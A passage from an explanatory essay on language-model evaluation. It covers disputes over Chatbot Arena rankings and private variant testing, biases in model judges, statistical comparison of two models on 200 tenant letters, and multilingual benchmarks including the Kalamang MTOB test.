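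Ruder's claim was too strong even by his own reasoning, because the Arena sends questions through companies' APIs, a kind of leak he warned about a month later. Still, he was right that voters' tastes can be "exploited and optimized for". In April 2025, Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model customized to appeal to voters. The Arena's operators added the public version to the site and said Meta should have made the customization clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025).

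### Publishing the best of ten

Singh and colleagues also found that Meta had tested 27 variants privately before releasing Llama 4. The model it then made public took second place, according to the abstract of the conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which no longer names the company. A developer who can test many variants and publish one score will tend to publish a score that is high partly by luck.

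Suppose a developer enters ten identical models whose true rating is 1200, and each collects n votes against evenly matched opponents. Ignoring ties and any error in the opponents' ratings, the standard error of each rating is roughly:

SE ≈ (400 / ln 10) × 2 / √n ≈ 347 / √n

With 1,000 votes, the standard error is 11 points. The highest of ten such scores is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true value, so the developer can expect to publish about 1217 for a model whose true score is 1200. Those 17 points raise the predicted chance of beating a 1200-rated model only from 50% to 52%, but models in the ranking have similar scores. When Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, they scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. LMArena replied, correctly, that this difference is within the margin of error, but a developer who publishes only the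 higher score benefits from that error.

The two sides disagree about the size of the effect. Simulations by Singh and colleagues give two inconsistent figures, about 100 points for ten variants in a summary and about 50 points for twenty in the main text. LMArena estimates 11 points for fifty variants with 3,000 votes. The rough formula above gives 14 for that case, so LMArena's figure is plausible if the gain comes from luck alone. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena adds that the larger gains come from assuming that the variants differ in quality, and that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's purpose. That defense is reasonable as long as the variant Arena voters like best is also the best one for its users.

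Luck affects rankings even without private tests, because the model in first place is more likely than the others to have been lucky. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) corrected for this on 14 benchmarks. The top score fell by more than a percentage point on seven of them, and on 12 the data were not enough to distinguish the leader from at least one other model.

LMArena rejected the charge of favoritism, saying that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, that any developer could submit variants, and that it had tested nine for Cohere since January 2025. It also disputed the figure of 8.8% for the share of open models, putting it at 40.9%. Most of the disagreement over that figure is about labels, since Singh and colleagues count fully open-source models separately, at 8.9%, and their total is 38.6% when open-weight models are included.

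The site, now a company called Arena, has since changed some of its rules. Under its policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a model tested before release has a "preliminary" score until it collects enough fresh votes, and Arena publicly lists the models it has retired. If a developer gets a leaderboard score before release, it must confirm in writing that the public model will be identical to the one tested. Developers can still test several variants and see the results in private, although Singh and colleagues wanted a strict limit on the number of variants and every score published. Arena also continues to give developers conversation data from these tests to help them improve their models.

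Like Ruder, all eight computer scientists interviewed for *The Trust Paradox* (2026) distrusted leaderboards but still used them as a rough guide. Eight people are too few to generalize from.

### Model judges since 2024

Later work suggests that the bias towards one position depends heavily on the judge. In a revised version of *With a Grain of SALT* (2024), DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, gave largely the same verdicts when the answers were swapped (a kappa of 0.70 to 0.80). *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini preferred the first answer on 21 of 29 questions, which is unlikely to be chance. GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17, which could be chance. On individual questions, however, order had a significant effect on both judges in 24 of the 29 cases. Newer models have overtaken both of these small ones, so the figures are weak evidence about the best judges of late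 2026.

A consistent judge can still be wrong. In *JudgeBench* (2024), a judge built on GPT-4o chose the correct answer from difficult pairs 57% of the time, barely better than guessing. Model judges also still have the weakness for style that Ruder worried about. In *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026), researchers rewrote scientific ideas in different styles without changing the content, and found that the style swayed model judges' verdicts. They propose adding a program that identifies a text's stylistic features and tells the judge to discount them.

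## Tests for particular uses and languages

A model that wins votes on Chatbot Arena may still be a poor choice for a particular job. Ruder wrote that "utility is in the eye of the user," and in May 2024 he predicted that people would rely less on public benchmark results and that being able to test a model on their own tasks would become much more important.

Ruder wrote that testers need to know how to evaluate models efficiently and robustly, have the infrastructure to do it, and understand the subject well enough to see how a model could handle the problem. He didn't elaborate, but knowledge of evaluation presumably includes sampling and statistics, and the infrastructure is mostly software that gives every model the same inputs and records the answers. Expertise in the subject also helps testers decide what counts as a good answer. A lawyer, for example, knows which omissions make a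 contract summary useless.

### Behavioral tests

A behavioral test checks whether a model does one particular thing. A program can often do the checking, which avoids the biases of human raters and model judges. In November 2023, Ruder gave LMentry, IFEval and M2C as examples. IFEval has 541 prompts, each with at least one instruction that a program can verify, such as writing only in capital letters. M2C, which Ruder developed with a co-author, uses templates to test how models handle the grammatical features of different languages.

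*Multi-lingual Functional Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Raji and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) illustrates templates with a sum about a girl who buys two red apples and three green ones. A program can substitute other names, colors and numbers and calculate the new answer. If a model's answer changes when only the name or the color does, the model can't do this kind of sum reliably. One template produces many questions, so memorizing a published version helps a model less.

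Ruder noted that such tests suit only certain uses. A program can check that a letter of complaint has fewer than 200 words, but not that it is persuasive. He therefore advised people to design an evaluation "with a target application in mind".

### Comparing two models on 200 documents

Suppose a housing association is choosing between two models, A and B, to read tenants' letters and identify the repair each tenant requests. Staff draw 200 letters at random from the past year, because the letters they remember are probably the unusual ones. They set aside another 30 for trying out instructions, because adjusting the instructions on the 200 test letters would overfit them to the test.

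Two staff members then write down the correct repair for each letter before seeing any model's answer. If they disagree, the letter may be ambiguous, and a model should not lose a point for an answer that fits either reading. In 2021, Ruder recommended collecting several annotations to find such cases, and reporting how often the annotators agree. Finally, staff give both models the same instructions and grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

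Model A gets 164 letters right (82%) and model B gets 152 (76%). To judge whether this six-point gap could be luck, the staff should look at the letters that only one model got right. Suppose A alone was right on 26 letters and B alone on 14. If the models were equally good, each of these 40 letters would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 would occur about 8% of the time. Researchers usually want that figure to be below 5%. The standard error of the gap is:

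SE = √(26 + 14 − (26 − 14)² / 200) / 200 ≈ 0.031

That is 3.1 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about zero to 12 points, so Model A might be much better or no better at all.

Suppose instead that A alone was right on 14 letters and B alone on 2. The gap is still six points, but chance would produce such an uneven split only 0.4% of the time, so A is very probably better. Both cases give the same two percentages, so the staff need to keep the result for every letter to tell the cases apart. If the models disagree as often as in the first case, the staff would need about 430 letters for an 80% chance of detecting a true six-point gap.

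Ruder used similar reasoning in 2021. As models improve, the strongest ones differ on fewer questions, while budgets keep benchmarks at roughly the same size. He therefore recommended testing for statistical significance and including many examples, hard ones, or both.

Many public tests are too small by this standard. In *Déjà Vu*, Kreutzer, Briakou and colleagues (2025) reviewed multilingual tests in which models write free text, and found that most have fewer than 500 prompts per language. They also compared two small models, Aya Expanse 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, in 23 languages. A few prompts were enough to tell the models apart in Hebrew, but 300 were not enough in Chinese. Kreutzer and colleagues add that making more comparisons leads to more false alarms. A common correction is to divide the threshold by the number of comparisons, so someone making five would require 1% instead of 5%.

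Even a real gap may not be worth paying for. On 10,000 letters a year, a six-point gap means 600 fewer mistakes, which the association would have to weigh against any difference in price. It would also have to consider the kind of mistake, since missing a gas leak is far worse than missing a dripping tap.

### Costs, and effects in real use

Ruder admitted that "very few have the means" to compare many models exhaustively. Even in this small test, the two staff members would each need about 17 hours to label the 200 letters at five minutes each, and the association would still need someone who understands the statistics.

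Ruder also expected institutions to keep such tests private, since publishing them would contaminate them. Other housing associations would then have to repeat the work. If one reports 82% for model A and another reports 90% for model B on different letters, nobody can tell which model is better. Use-specific tests can therefore help one organization choose a model, but researchers still need public benchmarks to compare results.

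In *NLG Evaluation*, the computer scientist Ehud Reiter (2026) wants researchers to go further and measure what happens when people use a system. His example is a study by Bean and colleagues of health advice from language models. The models did well when they received a description of a patient's situation directly, or when another model played the patient. They did much worse with real people, who often explained themselves confusingly. A test on saved documents would have missed this problem, even if the documents came from the right field.

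The housing association might measure the effect by using the model for a randomly chosen half of the letters and checking whether those tenants get their repairs sooner. Reiter lists several methods, including randomized trials like this one and before-and-after comparisons. He expects most evaluations in 2036 to still use simpler and cheaper techniques, so he is proposing these methods as an addition to tests like Ruder's.

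Reiter also warns about rare failures. He considers a medical system unacceptable if it gives harmful advice in 0.1% of cases, even if the rest of its advice is good. A test of such a system with 200 cases would have an 82% chance of finding no harmful advice. Use-specific tests of that size can show which model is better on average, but they provide little evidence of safety.

### What tests in English miss

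Language is the clearest case of a need that the standard tests overlook, because a model's score in English may poorly predict its performance in Yoruba or Thai. In his 2021 blog post, Ruder urged benchmark designers to collect at least some test data in languages other than English.

He gave more detailed advice in a talk later that year, *Challenges and Opportunities in Multilingual Evaluation* (Ruder, 2021). Translating an English test is comparatively cheap, but the translated text differs from what people write naturally, and its content remains Western. One reasoning test includes bowling balls, hamburgers and lotteries, which some languages have no words of their own for. Ruder recommended working with native speakers, who can also advise whether a task is useful to their community.

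Metrics can fail too. Ruder showed two translations of "Her village is large" into Shipibo, a language of Peru, that differ only in the ending of one word. BLEU, which matches whole words, would count that word as wrong if the reference used the other ending. He suggested chrF, which compares sequences of characters and would give partial credit. He also warned that average scores overstate how well models perform, because most languages in existing datasets have plenty of data.

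Ruder faced some of these problems when he presented Command R+ in April 2024. Cohere had trained the model on 23 languages, focusing on ten that are important in business. Ruder reported that it beat Claude 3 Sonnet and Mistral Large on translation and language-specific tests in Japanese, and was competitive with GPT-4 Turbo. One of the tests was a Japanese version of MT-Bench with GPT-4 as the judge, and he warned in a footnote that "this evaluation is biased towards GPT4-turbo". If so, the test understated how well Command R+ did against GPT-4 Turbo, but he did not measure the bias. He said in another footnote that Mistral Large did not officially support the languages tested, which makes Cohere's win over it less impressive.

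Judges may also be less reliable in some languages than in others. *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (Liu, Fan and Fu, 2026) tests a model that outputs the probability of a verdict instead of writing one. The model was competitive with GPT-6.1 on most multilingual judging tasks at a small fraction of the cost, but it accepted wrong answers more often in low-resource languages than in English. Such a judge would overrate models in the languages with the fewest other tests.

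The cost of using a model also depends on the language. Companies usually charge by the token. Ruder pointed out that, at the same price per token, users pay twice as much for a model whose tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) produces twice as many tokens for the same text.

### Learning Kalamang from a book

In February 2024, Ruder described MTOB (Machine Translation from One Book), a test that avoids many of the faults he had found elsewhere. It tests whether a model can translate between English and Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers in the Indonesian part of New Guinea. Kalamang is almost absent from the web, so a model has to rely on the materials supplied with the task. It also isn't closely related to any widely spoken language, which limits what a model could infer from other languages.

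The materials are similar to what a person might use: a grammar book of about 500 pages, a bilingual word list, and roughly 400 pairs of translated sentences. Garrett Tanzer, the MTOB paper's first author, provided the human comparison by learning from the same materials. He read the grammar for more than ten hours, then translated the test sentences over several weeks, looking things up as he went. Ruder thought this comparison was a reasonable standard, because nobody could be expected to reach a native speaker's level from these materials.

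Tanzer and his colleagues also got the Kalamang community's permission to use its language, a step Ruder called crucial. The linguist who wrote the grammar was a co-author. Ruder hoped for more tests with realistic materials and a human comparison, and for more collaboration of this kind.

In the original study, every model did worse than Tanzer, and Claude 2 came closest. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which can take in the whole book at once, later did much better at translating into Kalamang, and Google reported that it performed close to the level of the human learner. Ruder was impressed, but wrote that the model should also be compared with simpler methods, such as training a model on the materials or retrieving only the relevant passages.

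Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2025) made such comparisons in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, and their findings changed what the result seemed to mean. They separated the book's translated examples from its grammar explanations and gave each part to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a cheaper model than Pro. The table shows scores on chrF++, a version of chrF that also compares words, on a scale from 0 to 100.

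| Materials provided | Into Kalamang | Into English | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 | 0 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 | 99,600 |
| Translated examples only | 30.8 | 34.7 | 18,300 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 | 81,300 |

The examples alone worked as well as the whole book for translating into English, at less than a fifth of the length. The whole book was 3.6 points better for translating into Kalamang. Aycock and colleagues attribute this to vocabulary, because the scores closely followed the share of the test's words that appeared in the prompt. Adding a word-by-word analysis to the examples shrank the gap to 0.7 points. A small translation model they trained on the examples scored 34.2 into Kalamang, almost the same as Gemini with the book, but did worse into English.

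They also criticized the test because it had only 50 short, easy sentences in each direction and the human learner could pick up knowledge from those sentences as he worked. In Google's evaluation, a learner who was not fluent rated both the models' translations and his own, so "close to human-level" means only that he rated the models' translations nearly as high as his own.

*Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation* (Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues, 2026) partly supports Aycock and colleagues. Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues trained a small model to use such materials for other languages and then tested it on Kalamang. Its chrF score for translation into Kalamang was 34.6 with all the materials, 33.2 without the grammar passages, 27.3 without the sentence pairs and 26.3 without the dictionary. However, the model received only two grammar passages at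 a time, so this was a weak test of what a model can learn from a whole grammar book.

Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026), in *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*, found that models can follow grammatical rules. They invented pairs of languages and gave the models exact rules for translating between them. GPT-5 was almost perfect with small grammars and short sentences, but its accuracy fell sharply as the grammars approached the size a human language would need. The failure with the Kalamang book may therefore be due more to the book's length, or to its being written for linguists, than to a general inability to use grammar.

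A translation with a higher score may still be unusable. In *RASHID* (Bafna, Shim and colleagues, 2026), researchers disguised ten well-documented languages by swapping their letters, so the languages were new to GPT-5.1 but the researchers could still decode and grade its output. Given a dictionary, examples and grammatical information, GPT-5.1 avoided the worst possible grade from an automatic error count on only 11.9% of its translations into English and 1% of those into the disguised languages. The texts were whole paragraphs, which are harder than MTOB's short sentences, and newer models may do better. But even nonsensical word-for-word translations received some credit from chrF, so modest chrF scores on Kalamang are weak evidence that the translations are usable.

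Ruder cautioned that text-based tools are of limited use for the many languages that are mainly spoken and have no standard spelling. He thought models that process speech would be more important for these languages, and he wanted evaluations to start from what a community needs. He also saw promise in supporting creoles and regional varieties of larger languages, which may serve these speakers better than written translation into their local language.

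### Translated tests today

Wu, Wang and colleagues later reviewed 2,024 papers on multilingual benchmarks from 2021 to 2024 in *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (2025). English was still the most common language, even though they excluded English-only tests. About 61% of the benchmarks used text originally written in the language being tested, so translation is less dominant than Ruder's warnings might suggest.

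Wu and colleagues also checked how well benchmark scores matched human judgements of the models. For Chinese, the correlation was 0.68 for a test built from local material, but only 0.47 and 0.49 for two translated ones. This supports Ruder's preference for original data, though one language is a narrow basis for a general rule. The subject also matters, since scores on translated maths problems and science questions matched human judgements well, with correlations of 0.70 to 0.85.

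One reason is that some subjects depend more on culture. Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024), in *Global MMLU*, had people examine 2,850 MMLU questions and found that 28% required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. Of the questions that required geographical knowledge, 84.9% were about North America or Europe. The team released a version in 42 languages that lets testers score the culturally sensitive questions separately. Ruder, by then at Meta, is the 13th of its 24 authors, so he did not lead the project.

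The ranking of 14 models changed more on the culturally sensitive questions than on the others, with models moving by a total of 7.3 places on average, compared with 3.7. Culture may not be the only cause. There are fewer sensitive questions, which makes rankings less stable. The subjects also differ: more than half of the sensitive questions are from the humanities, while nearly half of the others are from science and maths. A model that is strong in maths could drop in the ranking because of the mix of subjects alone.

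Translating prompts can also favor one model over another, even when the content stays the same. Kreutzer and colleagues took prompts that people had written in five languages, translated them into another language and back, and compared Aya Expanse 8B with Google's Gemma 2 9B. On the original prompts, Aya's win rate was 18 percentage points higher than Gemma's. Translating with Google Translate widened the lead by two points on average, and translating with a larger Aya model widened it by 14. Three of the five authors work at Cohere, which makes Aya, so this finding goes against their employer's interest.

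A comparison of Aya with Qwen2.5 7B illustrates Ruder's point about averages. Aya led by an average of 49 points across 23 languages, but it led by 93 points in Hebrew and trailed by 21 in English. Someone who used the average to choose a model for English would have picked the weaker one.

Behavioral tests also need adapting. When Ojewale and colleagues translated IFEval into French, Spanish, Hindi, Arabic and Yoruba, they had to drop 170 of the 541 prompts, partly because instructions about capital letters make no sense in Arabic or Hindi script. On the remaining prompts, the six open models scored 56% to 88% in English but only 12% to 23% in Yoruba. Even among well-resourced languages, a small gap on one test did not guarantee a small gap on another. Aya Expanse 32B's results in English, French and Spanish differed by about 6 points on ordinary multilingual benchmarks but by about 26 on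 the translated IFEval.
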